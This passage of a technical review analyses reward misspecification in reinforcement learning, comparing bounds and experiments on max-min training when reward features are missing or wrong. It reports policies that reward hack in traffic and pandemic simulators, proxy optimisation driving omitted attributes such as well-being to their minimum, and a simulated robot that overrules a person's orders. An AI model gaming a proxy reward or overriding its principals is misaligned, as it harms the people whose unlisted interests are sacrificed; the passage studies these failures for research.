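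### Features that a learner cannot observe

Apprenticeship learning has the same weakness, since a learner that matches an expert's known features may differ from the expert in everything else. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1. The learner does not observe the features $\phi$ themselves, only $A\phi$, where the matrix $A$ may drop some of them or mix them together. Their "teaching risk" is

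$$\rho = \max_{\lVert v\rVert\le 1,\ Av=0}\ \theta^\top v.$$

The vectors $v$ with $Av=0$ are the changes in feature expectations that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is 0 if none of these changes affects the true reward and 1 if the true reward depends only on them.

Suppose the learner matches the expert's observed feature expectations to within $\varepsilon$. Its true return then differs from the expert's by less than

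$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho\,d,$$

where $d$ is the largest distance between any two policies' feature expectations, and $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ shrinks a change that the learner can fully detect. To prove this, they split the difference between the two policies into a detectable and an undetectable part. The detectable part is small because the learner has matched it, and the undetectable part can cost at most $\rho$ times its length.

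On the two-lane road, an agent that observes only speed and lane has a teaching risk of 0.8. It cannot distinguish policy A from a policy that drives fast 38% of the time in each lane and slowly 12% of the time in each. The two policies' feature expectations differ by 0.48, only in the interaction between speed and lane, so their true returns differ by 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384. The general bound uses the largest distance between any two policies' feature expectations. If every mixture of the four situations is possible, that distance is 2.83 and the bound is 0.8 × 2.83 = 2.26, nearly six times the actual gap.

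When a learner cannot detect everything that affects the reward, an expert can protect it by demonstrating a policy that is not the best. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, from −1 to 1, and a learner that can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A policy that does the same at the left end looks identical to the learner and is the worst of those they consider. If the expert instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner may move between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much less harmful.

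Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of possible feature expectations has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, the set has corners instead, and one corner can be best for a range of weights, so a small error in the features may leave the best policy unchanged.

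In experiments by Haug and colleagues, learners imitated the best policy in 20 × 20 grids whose true rewards depended on 100 features. Random matrices limited what the learners observed. Results varied less as the teaching risk fell, but learners often did well even when it was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative. This was a mild test, though, because the missing information was random and the learners were imitating a good policy. An agent that searches for ways to raise the known features is more likely to find one that sacrifices the missing ones.

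### When listed and missing features compete

The worst case in the residual formula requires the policy to change in exactly the direction that the missing part of the reward penalises. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which optimisation always pushes in a harmful direction, so a harmful change need not be a coincidence.

In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, such as revenue or well-being, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it,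 use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, and so increase the proxy further.

Training against the worst weights does not prevent this, because the adversary can only weight the listed features and so cannot penalize a loss of well-being that none of them measures. The proof requires only that the robot can raise its objective by raising the listed attributes. A worst-case return over a fixed set of non-negative weights meets this condition, since raising every listed attribute improves it whichever weights the adversary picks.

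The person's loss depends on how the attributes trade off. Suppose two attributes $x$ and $y$ both start at 0, the person's utility is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. If the resource constraint is $e^x + e^y \le 2$ and $y$ can fall to −10, the robot gains only 0.69 in $x$ for a loss of 10 in $y$. If the constraint is $x+y\le 0$ instead, $x$ rises by as much as $y$ falls, and the person loses nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an ignored attribute has a low enough minimum, exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Only the first example satisfies this condition. Skalse and colleagues describe the result as limited to environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost.

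Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The system starts at (1, 5, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. If the proxy counts only revenue and quality, utility may first rise, to as much as 20 when all four are equal. It then falls to 14.1 when revenue and quality are both 7.07 and the other two are zero. The loss in this example is limited because pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

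The assumption that everything competes is strong. Under ordinary driving, velocity and commute time improve together, and they conflict only when cars stop on the ramp. Driving fast on the two-lane road also doesn't force the agent to match speeds with the wrong lanes. The model fits best when the agent has made all the harmless improvements and can raise the listed features only by making something else worse.

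### Errors that grow with the number of features

The bounds so far concern policies for a given approximate reward. If the designer estimates the weights from data, the misfit also distorts the estimates. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies this in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward, but the actions do not affect what happens next. Each action has $k$ known features, and a weighted sum of them predicts every action's reward to within $\varepsilon$.

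Finding an action within about $\varepsilon$ of the best can take an enormous number of tests. A high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of feature vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose each action has one of these vectors, and one action has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0. If the weights equal the good action's feature vector, they predict 1 for that action and nearly 0 for the rest, so the features fit to within a small error. Yet testing a bad action reveals nothing about which of the others is the good one. With 1,000 features, finding an action within $2\varepsilon$ of the best may take about 18 trillion tests.

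A learner that accepts a larger error needs far fewer. By testing about $4k\log\log k + 16$ well-chosen actions and fitting the weights by least squares, it can find an action within about

$$2\varepsilon\big(1+\sqrt{2k}\big)$$

of the best. With 1,000 features, this means fewer than 8,000 tests and an error of about $91\varepsilon$. The proof relies on a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz about the design of experiments. It guarantees a set of test actions that covers the features so well that an error of $\varepsilon$ on the tested actions grows to at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}$ on any other.

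Data from a reference policy rarely form such a good design. If the designer fits the weights to that data and the misfit there is at most $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that errors in the weights can shift a new policy's predicted return by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D^2}$. For a policy at feature distance $D = 5$, this is about $5.1\varepsilon$. So feature distance also measures how much a small misfit in the reference data can distort a prediction. Any misfit in the places the new policy visits adds to this error.

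The error does not grow in this way if the new cases come from the same distribution as the data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the average squared error of an ordinary regression with $n$ observations is then of order $k/n + \varepsilon^2$, with no factor multiplying $\varepsilon$. The problem arises when the learner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, because the model often overestimates that action's reward.

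More data does not remove the error caused by wrong features. When the learner has to earn rewards while it learns, its total shortfall over $n$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{kn} + \varepsilon n\sqrt k$, apart from logarithmic factors. Averaged over the rounds, the first term shrinks as $n$ grows, but the second stays at $\varepsilon\sqrt k$. For reinforcement learning with a simulator, the proven error in total discounted reward is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in predicting the long-run value of actions under every policy, and keeping it small is more demanding than predicting rewards accurately.

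The same dependence on $\sqrt k$ appears when an opponent can change the losses in every round. van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, call an algorithm robust to misspecification if its total shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$k\sqrt T + \alpha\,\varepsilon\sqrt k\,T,$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm has to know $\varepsilon$ in advance. The best possible value of $\alpha$ is 1, and some algorithms have a larger one. With three features, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, the second term overtakes the first after about 30,000 rounds if one ignores constants and logarithms.

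In their application, they replace an unknown set of average actions with an estimate from observed examples and treat the estimation error as misspecification. More examples reduce this error, but a missing feature leaves the same $\varepsilon$ however many rounds the learner plays.

### Average and worst-case errors

The published bounds differ mainly in which error is assumed to be small. The table gives average losses per step or per round, and "about" means that constants and logarithms are omitted.

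| Result | Error that must be small | Possible loss from that error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual formula | Typical misfit $b$ under the reference policy | $b\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}$ |
| Barreto and colleagues | Largest misfit $\delta$ in any state-action pair | $2\delta$ |
| Haug and colleagues | Undetectable share $\rho$ of the true weights | $\rho$ times the largest distance between policies |
| Lattimore and colleagues | Largest misfit $\varepsilon$ for any action | about $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ |
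| van Erven and colleagues | Largest misfit $\varepsilon$ in any round | about $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | None, since one missing attribute is enough | no limit under their conditions |

All the losses in the table are worst-case. Even the residual formula, the only one that starts from an average error, assumes the worst residual of that size. The regression result that Lattimore and colleagues cite for comparison is the only average-case guarantee, and it applies only while the agent's behaviour follows the distribution of the data.

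A designer who can label some of the reference policy's steps with the true reward can estimate $b$. These labels can't be used to estimate $\delta$, because $\delta$ also covers places the reference policy never visits, and calculating $\rho$ requires the true weights. So $b$ is the easiest of the three to measure, but it provides the least information about unfamiliar behaviour.

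## How do trained policies perform on features they were not trained on?

Liu and colleagues gave each trained policy two worst-case scores. For the first, the adversary reweights the features of the proxy, which were available in training. For the second, it reweights the features of the true reward, some of which were not available in training. In both tasks, Linear Max-Min's second score was lower than its first, while Max-Min's two scores were the same. Linear Max-Min still earned more true reward than Max-Min in both tasks.

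### The two tasks

In the traffic task, the second test replaces velocity with commute time and keeps acceleration and headway.

The other task is the pandemic simulator, where the agent sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The reference policy is a network trained to imitate a mixture of realistic and hand-written lockdown policies. The proxy penalises infections (weight 10), the level of restrictions (0.1) and abrupt changes in the rules (0.01). The true reward also includes political cost (10).

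The second test in the pandemic task adds a feature without removing any. Adding a feature cannot raise a policy's score under an exact adversary, because the adversary can always give the new feature zero weight. In the traffic task, one feature replaces another, so scores can rise or fall.

Liu and colleagues compared four training methods: the original ORPO, ORPO with a fully trained discriminator, Max-Min and Linear Max-Min. In both tests, the two max-min methods used an $r$ of 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic. The reference policy would score 0 on every test.

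| Worst case over weighted sums | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true reward's features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | **−0.06** | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Linear Max-Min | **0.20** | −0.12 | **0.65** | **−0.17** |

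In the traffic task, the two max-min methods swap ranks. The final gap of 0.06 is small, but larger than the reported spreads of about 0.01. In the pandemic task, Linear Max-Min's score drops more but is still the highest. Linear Max-Min was the only method with positive scores, and its scores were no longer positive in either task once the features changed. None of the four methods guarantees an improvement over the reference policy when the adversary can use the true reward's features.

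### Why Max-Min's scores did not change

The worst reward for Max-Min's traffic policy is almost entirely headway, with a weight of 0.96 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. Headway is on both feature lists, so replacing velocity with commute time made hardly any difference. Max-Min's pandemic policy never incurs political cost, so penalizing political cost can't lower its score.

Liu and colleagues interpret the unchanged scores as a sign of strong robustness to new features. But ORPO with a fully trained discriminator was almost as stable in both tasks, and it never trained against an adversary. Like Max-Min, it penalises all changes in behaviour, including those the listed features don't capture. The reference policy also incurs no political cost, since its true and proxy returns are both −12.01. A policy that stays close to it will probably avoid political cost even if nobody thought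 to penalise it. This protects only against harms that the reference policy itself avoids.

Linear Max-Min has no such protection. In the second test, the worst-case weights fell mainly on features left out of its training. The adversary put a weight of 0.91 on commute time in traffic and 0.97 on political cost in the pandemic.

### Returns under the true reward

The worst-case scores cover rewards that might have been true. Liu and colleagues also measured each policy's return under the actual true reward. Here are the raw returns for all five of their tasks:

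| True return | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | **−666** | −12.84 | −49.7 | **9.10** | **16.51** |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | **−48.2** | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | **−9.90** | – | – | – |

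Linear Max-Min beats Max-Min in both tasks where it was tested, with normalised scores of 16.46 to 12.70 in traffic and 3.65 to 1.25 in the pandemic. The original ORPO has the highest true return in three of the five tasks, but its designers used the true reward to choose its penalty strength.

The pandemic result is surprising, because Linear Max-Min's policy incurs more political cost than any other. The raw returns show how much each policy gained on the listed features and how much of that it lost again:

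| Pandemic, change from the reference policy | Gain on the proxy | Political cost | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 1.40 | 2.23 | −0.83 |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Max-Min | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Linear Max-Min | 6.08 | 3.97 | 2.11 |

ORPO's policy is a case of reward hacking. Linear Max-Min's policy loses about two thirds of its gain but still comes out ahead. That outcome depends on the weight of political cost, which training did not take into account. If the weight were about 13 instead of 10, the same policy would only tie with Max-Min's. Above about 15, it would also be a case of reward hacking.

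One of Linear Max-Min's published pandemic figures is probably a misprint. Every other normalised pandemic score is the raw gain divided by about 0.8. By that rule, Linear Max-Min's normalised score of 3.65 corresponds to a raw return of −9.09, but the published return is −9.90, so someone may have swapped two digits. If the return is −9.09, the political cost is 3.16, the true gain is 2.92, and the two thresholds rise to about 16 and 19, but Linear Max-Min still comes first.

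The normalised true returns may also be in different units from the worst-case scores. In traffic, the normalised returns equal the raw gains divided by 20, but Liu and colleagues elsewhere give the proxy's standard deviation as 0.0002. Policies can safely be compared on the same measure, but a true return of 16.46 should not be compared with a worst case of −0.12.

The language-model task shows what happens when a proxy misses something, although it has no list of features. The proxy is a small reward model standing in for a much larger one. Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five small reward models, all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network on the same data. This produced the highest proxy score of all the methods (−0.17, against −0.21 for Max-Min and −0.23 for ORPO) but the smallest true gain (0.15, against 0.35 for Max-Min and 0.54 for ORPO). Averaging can cancel errors that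 differ between the five models, but it can't add a consideration that all five miss.

### Averages over 1,000 weightings

A single worst-case reward can be unrepresentative, so Liu and colleagues also tested the policies on many rewards. They sampled 1,000 sets of random weights between 0 and 1 for the true reward's features, all with a given correlation with the proxy. They computed the mean and spread of each policy's returns, and repeated this for different correlations without retraining the policies.

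Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest spread over a wide range of correlations in both tasks. Linear Max-Min did best near the correlations it had trained with, around 0.3 in traffic and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the pandemic. The reference policy had the lowest average throughout. At low correlations, the averages moved closer together and the spreads grew.

This test is narrower than it sounds, because averaging a policy's returns over many rewards is the same as computing its return under their average. At each correlation, the test therefore compares the policies' mean returns under only one reward. That reward may also be very different from the designer's. Before the filter for correlation, the random weights on abrupt rule changes and infections are equal on average, while the true reward weights infections a thousand times as heavily as abrupt rule changes.

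The spread is harder to interpret because the returns in this test are not normalised. A policy with small penalties on every feature has a small spread whatever the weights are. The reference policy had the largest spread in the pandemic. Liu and colleagues describe this as fragility, but the large spread may only mean that the policy's penalties are large.

### How reliable are the worst-case scores?

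An adversary that may choose any r-correlated reward produces very different scores:

| Worst case over any reward | Traffic | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 |
| ORPO, fully trained discriminator | −13,500 | −4,460,000 |
| Max-Min | −268 | −63 |
| Linear Max-Min | −11,900 | −682,000 |

Linear Max-Min does far worse than Max-Min here, as expected, because it ignores every change its features don't capture. Its traffic score implies a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 12,500, compared with about 280 for Max-Min. By the residual formula, a missing part of the reward with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 could lower Linear Max-Min's return by about 1.2 standard deviations, and Max-Min's by 0.03. So the features would have to be almost perfect for Linear Max-Min's guarantee to be useful in this task.

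These scores come from a discriminator, and nobody can check density ratios this large by counting. Linear Max-Min's score implies an average ratio so large that the discriminator's output has to reach about 19. If that output were off by 1 everywhere, the score would change by a factor of about 1.6. The scores also leave out places where the discriminator's output was infinite, which made up 0.04% of ORPO's time in traffic. Including them would remove any lower limit on ORPO's score.

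Training also seems to have fallen well short of the optimum. In traffic and the pandemic, every policy began as a copy of the reference policy, whose worst-case return is 0, so Max-Min's training lowered the worst-case return it was meant to raise. Liu and colleagues also trained traffic policies at different correlations. When tested at $r=0.9$, the policy trained for $r=0.9$ scored about −9,330, while the one trained for $r=0.3$ scored −22. If training had reached the optimum, the policy trained for $r=0.9$ would have scored at least as well as the other. The gap between Max-Min and Linear Max-Min could therefore partly reflect how well each training run went.

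The true reward also depends heavily on $r$. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference policy's true return at only two of the nine values tried, 0.3 and 0.4. In the pandemic task, it did so only at 0.7 and above. At the other values, its policies were reward hacking. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score picked a good value of $r$ in both tasks without using the true reward. This is evidence that the scores are useful for comparing runs, even if their size means little.

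Linear Max-Min's score of −0.17 in the pandemic is the hardest to accept. The reference policy's political cost is zero to two decimal places, so an exact adversary could give that feature an enormous weight. Linear Max-Min's policy incurs some political cost, so its exact worst case should be enormously negative. The published score is finite, probably because the algorithm estimates the reference policy's averages from the new policy's data, using an estimated density ratio that never reaches zero. With an exact calculation, Max-Min would win the second test in the pandemic too.

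Some of the worst weights also fail the earlier check that the squares of whitened weights add up to 1. The sum is 1.28 for Linear Max-Min in traffic with the true reward's features, and 1.76 for ORPO in the pandemic. Scaling the traffic weights down to length 1 would change Linear Max-Min's score from −0.12 to about −0.11, still worse than Max-Min's.

The experiment covers only two tasks, with three or four features in each, so it supports a modest conclusion that Linear Max-Min's worst-case advantage depends on having the right features, as Liu and colleagues also say. The experiment doesn't show that Linear Max-Min's policies are worse in practice when the features are wrong. The only direct measurements, the true returns, suggest the opposite.

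### Corrections that the robot's features cannot explain

The agents in these tasks get no input from people during training. A robot that learns its feature weights from people can fail in another way, by mistaking a request about a missing feature for a request about a listed one.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. People push the arm when they dislike what it is doing. A standard learner treats every push as evidence about the feature weights. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, the learner puts more weight on staying close to the table.

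Suppose the person wants to turn the cup upright, but the robot's only feature is the distance to the table. Turning the cup also moves it up or down a little, so the learner changes the weight on that distance, even though the person wasn't trying to correct it. In one example from the study, this made the arm's path start to oscillate.

Twelve people then pushed the arm to correct it in four tasks. The robot had the feature they were asked to correct in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. Bobu and colleagues compared the standard learner with one that learns less from pushes its features explain badly. They measured error as the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the path it should have learned. When the robot had the right feature, the two learners' errors did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). When the feature was missing, the standard learner's error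 was significantly larger (p = 0.001). Participants also reported more unwanted changes from the standard learner.

Neither learner could learn to keep the cup upright without a feature for its angle. The difference between them therefore measures how much the missing feature also damaged weights that were right before. An agent that trains against fixed weights avoids this damage because it learns nothing from people during training.

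Being cautious about unexplained behaviour does not always help. In a separate study by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people showed the arm how to carry the cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, but it had one for distance from a laptop on the table. Some people's paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from those paths the robot inferred with high confidence that distance from the laptop was what mattered. When people passed close to the laptop, it correctly had little confidence in any explanation.

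The laptop feature is a substitute, just as velocity is for commute time. It works while the laptop and the person are on the same side of the table. If someone moved the laptop to the other side, a robot that avoids it might carry the coffee straight past the person.

### Right features, wrong weights

A learned reward can also fail in a new setting even when all the features are right. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with two agents. A leader sets up the environment, and a follower then learns the best behaviour for it. The leader does not know the follower's reward and must infer it from what the follower does. The theory assumes this reward is a weighted sum of known features.

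Many different weights can explain the same behaviour in a single environment. They predict different behaviour once the leader changes the environment, so a leader that picks the wrong weights will mispredict the follower's response. But each change also produces new behaviour, which rules out more candidates. Kusaka and colleagues prove that enough variety in the environments identifies the true reward, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

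One experiment simulates a building with eight zones. The leader chooses the insulation and airflow, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. When a leader estimated the follower's reward only once, at the start, its estimate was far too steep. The gradients it used for its own decisions grew to around 10 million, compared with about 10 for a leader that combined estimates from successive environments. The leader with the single estimate also ended with a much lower return.

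Varying the environment works here because some weights are correct in every environment. If a feature is missing, such weights may not exist, and combining more environments would then produce a compromise between incorrect weights.

Kusaka and colleagues also discard the directions in which the features hardly vary, which Liu and colleagues warn against. The advice differs because the methods have different purposes. Leaving these directions out is better when estimating weights, because noise would determine the estimates along them, but an adversary needs them because it is meant to guard against what the data leave uncertain.

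### Are missing features worse than extra ones?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two errors directly in a simulation. A person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features with random values, and the person's reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top\phi(a)$. The person makes mistakes, ordering action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(a)/2)$, so better actions are more likely but not certain to be ordered. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under its estimate, even if the person ordered a different one.

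With the right features, the robot does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to overrule the person's mistakes. Extra features unrelated to the reward do not change this in the long run, and the robot's advantage still rises to its maximum as the person gives more orders. If features are missing, the robot can do worse than if it had obeyed.

Missing features also make a robot disobey more often than it should. In the extreme case, a robot knows only one of the ten features, and whatever weight it gives it, the best action is always the one with the highest or lowest value of that feature. The robot will refuse an order to take any of the other eight actions, however good the reason. Extra features make a robot obey more, because it has more weights available to make sense of any order.

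Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few. Their simulation favours this result, though, because the extra features are random and unrelated to the real ones, and the robot keeps receiving orders until it learns to ignore them. A max-min agent receives no evidence that a feature is irrelevant. If its adversary can penalise an irrelevant feature at the start of training, the adversary can still do so at the end, and the agent never stops being too cautious.

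Even so, missing features are more dangerous than redundant ones for max-min training. On the two-lane road, the redundant feature only reduced the agent's gain, while the missing one turned it into a loss.

The pandemic task shows that a missing feature need not ruin a policy. Liu and colleagues did not train a version of Linear Max-Min with political cost on its list, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown. The omission might even have helped, since an exact adversary with that feature would have forced the agent to avoid political cost completely. The policy that did best on the true reward accepted a good deal of political cost in exchange for a larger gain on the other features.

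## What can be done when the features may be wrong?

A designer who suspects that the feature list is incomplete has several options. The choice depends mostly on what information is available.

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the features may miss | An estimate of how much they miss | More caution, and a density ratio to estimate |
| Add features | A guess at what else might matter | More caution, and more quantities to estimate |
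| Learn a new feature from people | Someone who notices the problem and can demonstrate it | People's time |
| Repair the proxy | Comparisons between whole runs | People's time and repeated training |
| Inspect the worst-case weights | Someone to interpret them | Little, but they cannot reveal a missing feature |

### False confidence

Training against many possible weights can give a designer false confidence if the feature list is wrong. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to how robots learn objectives from people. Even methods that track uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct don't account for the possibility that none of them is.

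Being less certain about the weights does not help. On the two-lane road, policy A has a guaranteed return of 0.52$r$ against an adversary that can reweight speed and lane, which is 0.312 when $r = 0.6$. Lowering $r$ to 0.1 allows far more disagreement with the proxy, but the guarantee is still positive, at 0.052. The true return can be negative at either value of $r$, because the adversary cannot penalise the combination of speed and lane.

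*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the true reward belongs to the set of plausible ones, and its bound on the loss from a robust choice relies on this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the choice with the smallest worst-case loss may be unacceptable, and the designer then has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

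One reply is to doubt the set as well as the choice within it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give a decision rule for this. The decision maker has a set $Q$ of "structured" models, each with a scientific or practical rationale, but fears that none of them is correct. The rule therefore considers every other model $p$ too, at a price that rises with its distance from $Q$:

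$$\min_p\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \lambda\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)\Big\}.$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the outcome, and the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$. If $\lambda$ is infinite, only the structured models count and the rule is ordinary max-min. A smaller $\lambda$ represents more fear that the whole set is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the extra models a "protective belt".

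Their models are probability distributions, but the idea also applies to rewards. The weighted sums of features are the structured set, and residual rewards form the belt around it.

### A limited residual

The earlier formula for the cost of a residual gives a guarantee that a designer could train on directly. If the part of the true reward that the features miss has standard deviation $b$, the guarantee is $r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]$ minus two penalties, $\sqrt{1-r^2-b^2}\;x$ for wrong weights and $b\,y$ for missing features, where

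$$x = \sqrt{D^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}, \qquad y = \sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}.$$

This objective follows from the geometry of the problem and does not come from Liu and colleagues. It is valid if the proxy is a weighted sum of the features and the weights can have either sign. In a small environment, it is no harder to maximise than Max-Min's objective, because each penalty is a multiple of a length that is convex in the occupancy measure.

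To find the most harmful $b$, note that the total penalty is the dot product of $(\sqrt{1-r^2-b^2},\ b)$ and $(x, y)$. The first vector always has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the penalty is largest when the two point in the same direction, which happens at

$$b^* = \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{y}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}.$$

The penalty is then $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{x^2+y^2} = \sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}$, as in Max-Min. A designer who knows only an upper limit on $b$ should use the smaller of that limit and $b^*$.

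On the two-lane road, policy A's guarantee of $0.312 - 0.48b$ falls below policy B's 0.18 once $b$ exceeds 0.275. Replacing the limit on the adversary with a penalty of $\lambda b^2$ gives A a guarantee of $0.312 - 0.0576/\lambda$, provided $\lambda$ is at least 0.3. B is then better if $\lambda$ is below about 0.44.

The designer can also treat doubt about the weights differently from doubt about the features. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates a decision maker's fear that every structured model is wrong from their attitude to not knowing which one fits best. A reward designer could similarly average over the weights but still guard against the worst residual. If the weights are spread evenly around the proxy's, the objective becomes $r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - b\sqrt{\chi^2-D^2}$, which penalises only the changes in behaviour that the features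 miss.

The main objection to a residual term is that it brings back Max-Min's problems. Even a tiny $b$ makes the penalty infinite if the policy visits a place that the reference policy never visits. The designer can prevent this by also assuming that the residual is at most $\delta$ in such places. If $\delta$ is 5 standard deviations and the agent spends 1% of its time there, the extra loss is at most 0.05 standard deviations.

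The density ratios can also be enormous in places the reference policy does visit, which is why the guarantee for Linear Max-Min's traffic policy requires almost perfect features. But Liu and colleagues trained that policy without a residual term. A residual term would have discouraged it from moving so far in directions the features miss.

### Estimating the residual

If some of the reference policy's steps are labeled with the true reward, the designer can use regression to estimate $b^2$, the share of the variance that the features leave unexplained. When there are many features, estimating this share takes far fewer labels than finding the weights. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that when the $d$ features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, a number of labels proportional to $\sqrt d$ is enough. Finding the weights takes a number proportional to $d$.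 For 4,096 features, these numbers are 64 and 4,096, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the desired accuracy.

Pairs of labelled steps can be used to estimate how much of the reward's variance the features explain. For two independent steps, the centred rewards are multiplied together and then by the dot product of the two feature vectors. On average, this product equals the squared length of the best-fitting weight vector, which is the explained variance. A hundred labels give 4,950 pairs. The method needs more data when the features have an unknown covariance, and its guarantee assumes that the unexplained part is independent noise. A missing feature may violate that assumption because it can depend on the same situations as the listed features.

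Rare situations are a more basic problem. If a residual matters only 0.1% of the time under the reference policy, there is a 90% chance that none of 100 independent labels will include it, and it takes about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An estimate of $b$ from a small sample can therefore be close to zero even when the missing feature is dangerous. If the designer can also label the new policy's steps, it is better to measure that policy's true return directly than to estimate $b$. Labels from the reference policy are most useful when the new policy is too risky to try.

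An estimate of $b$ can also be too high, because some reward errors are harmless. A shaping term adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes such terms from the adversary's options. In a grid world, this method and standard max-min training both improved quickly at first, but the new method reached a substantially higher worst-case return. Its performance also fell less as the reward errors grew. A designer estimating $b$ could fit shaping terms alongside the features, so that $b$ includes only errors that affect the choice of policy.

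### Choosing a policy without knowing the residual

A designer can work out how large $b$ must be to change the decision, instead of estimating $b$ itself. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, recommend checks of this kind, which test whether the best action stays the same for all models near the one in use. On the two-lane road, the threshold is 0.275, so the designer only has to judge whether speed and lane explain more than about 92% of the variance in the true reward.

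If that is too hard to judge, the designer can look for a policy that does fairly well at every $b$. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) does this for statistical estimates. It compares each estimator with the best one available to someone who knows the limit on the error, and looks for the estimator with the smallest proportional disadvantage. The same idea works for policies, here with differences in place of proportions:

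| | Guarantee at $b=0$ | Guarantee at $b=0.8$ | Largest shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | **0.312** | −0.072 | 0.252 |
| Policy B | 0.18 | **0.18** | 0.132 |
| A with probability 34%, otherwise B | 0.225 | 0.093 | **0.087** |

The mixed policy chooses between A and B once at the start. It is not the best policy for any known $b$, but it always guarantees some improvement over the reference policy.

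### Adding candidate features

If the designer can guess which feature might be missing, adding it to the list lets the adversary represent the error through its choice of weights. This works even for a feature that is almost redundant under the reference policy. In the earlier example of cars driving a kilometre at 18 to 22 metres per second, a linear function of velocity explains 99.7% of the variance in journey times. Suppose a new policy makes 1% of journeys at 1 metre per second and the rest as before. With velocity as the only feature, the feature distance is about 0.12. Adding journey time raises it to about 38, because in ordinary driving journey time almost never differs this much from what the linear function predicts.

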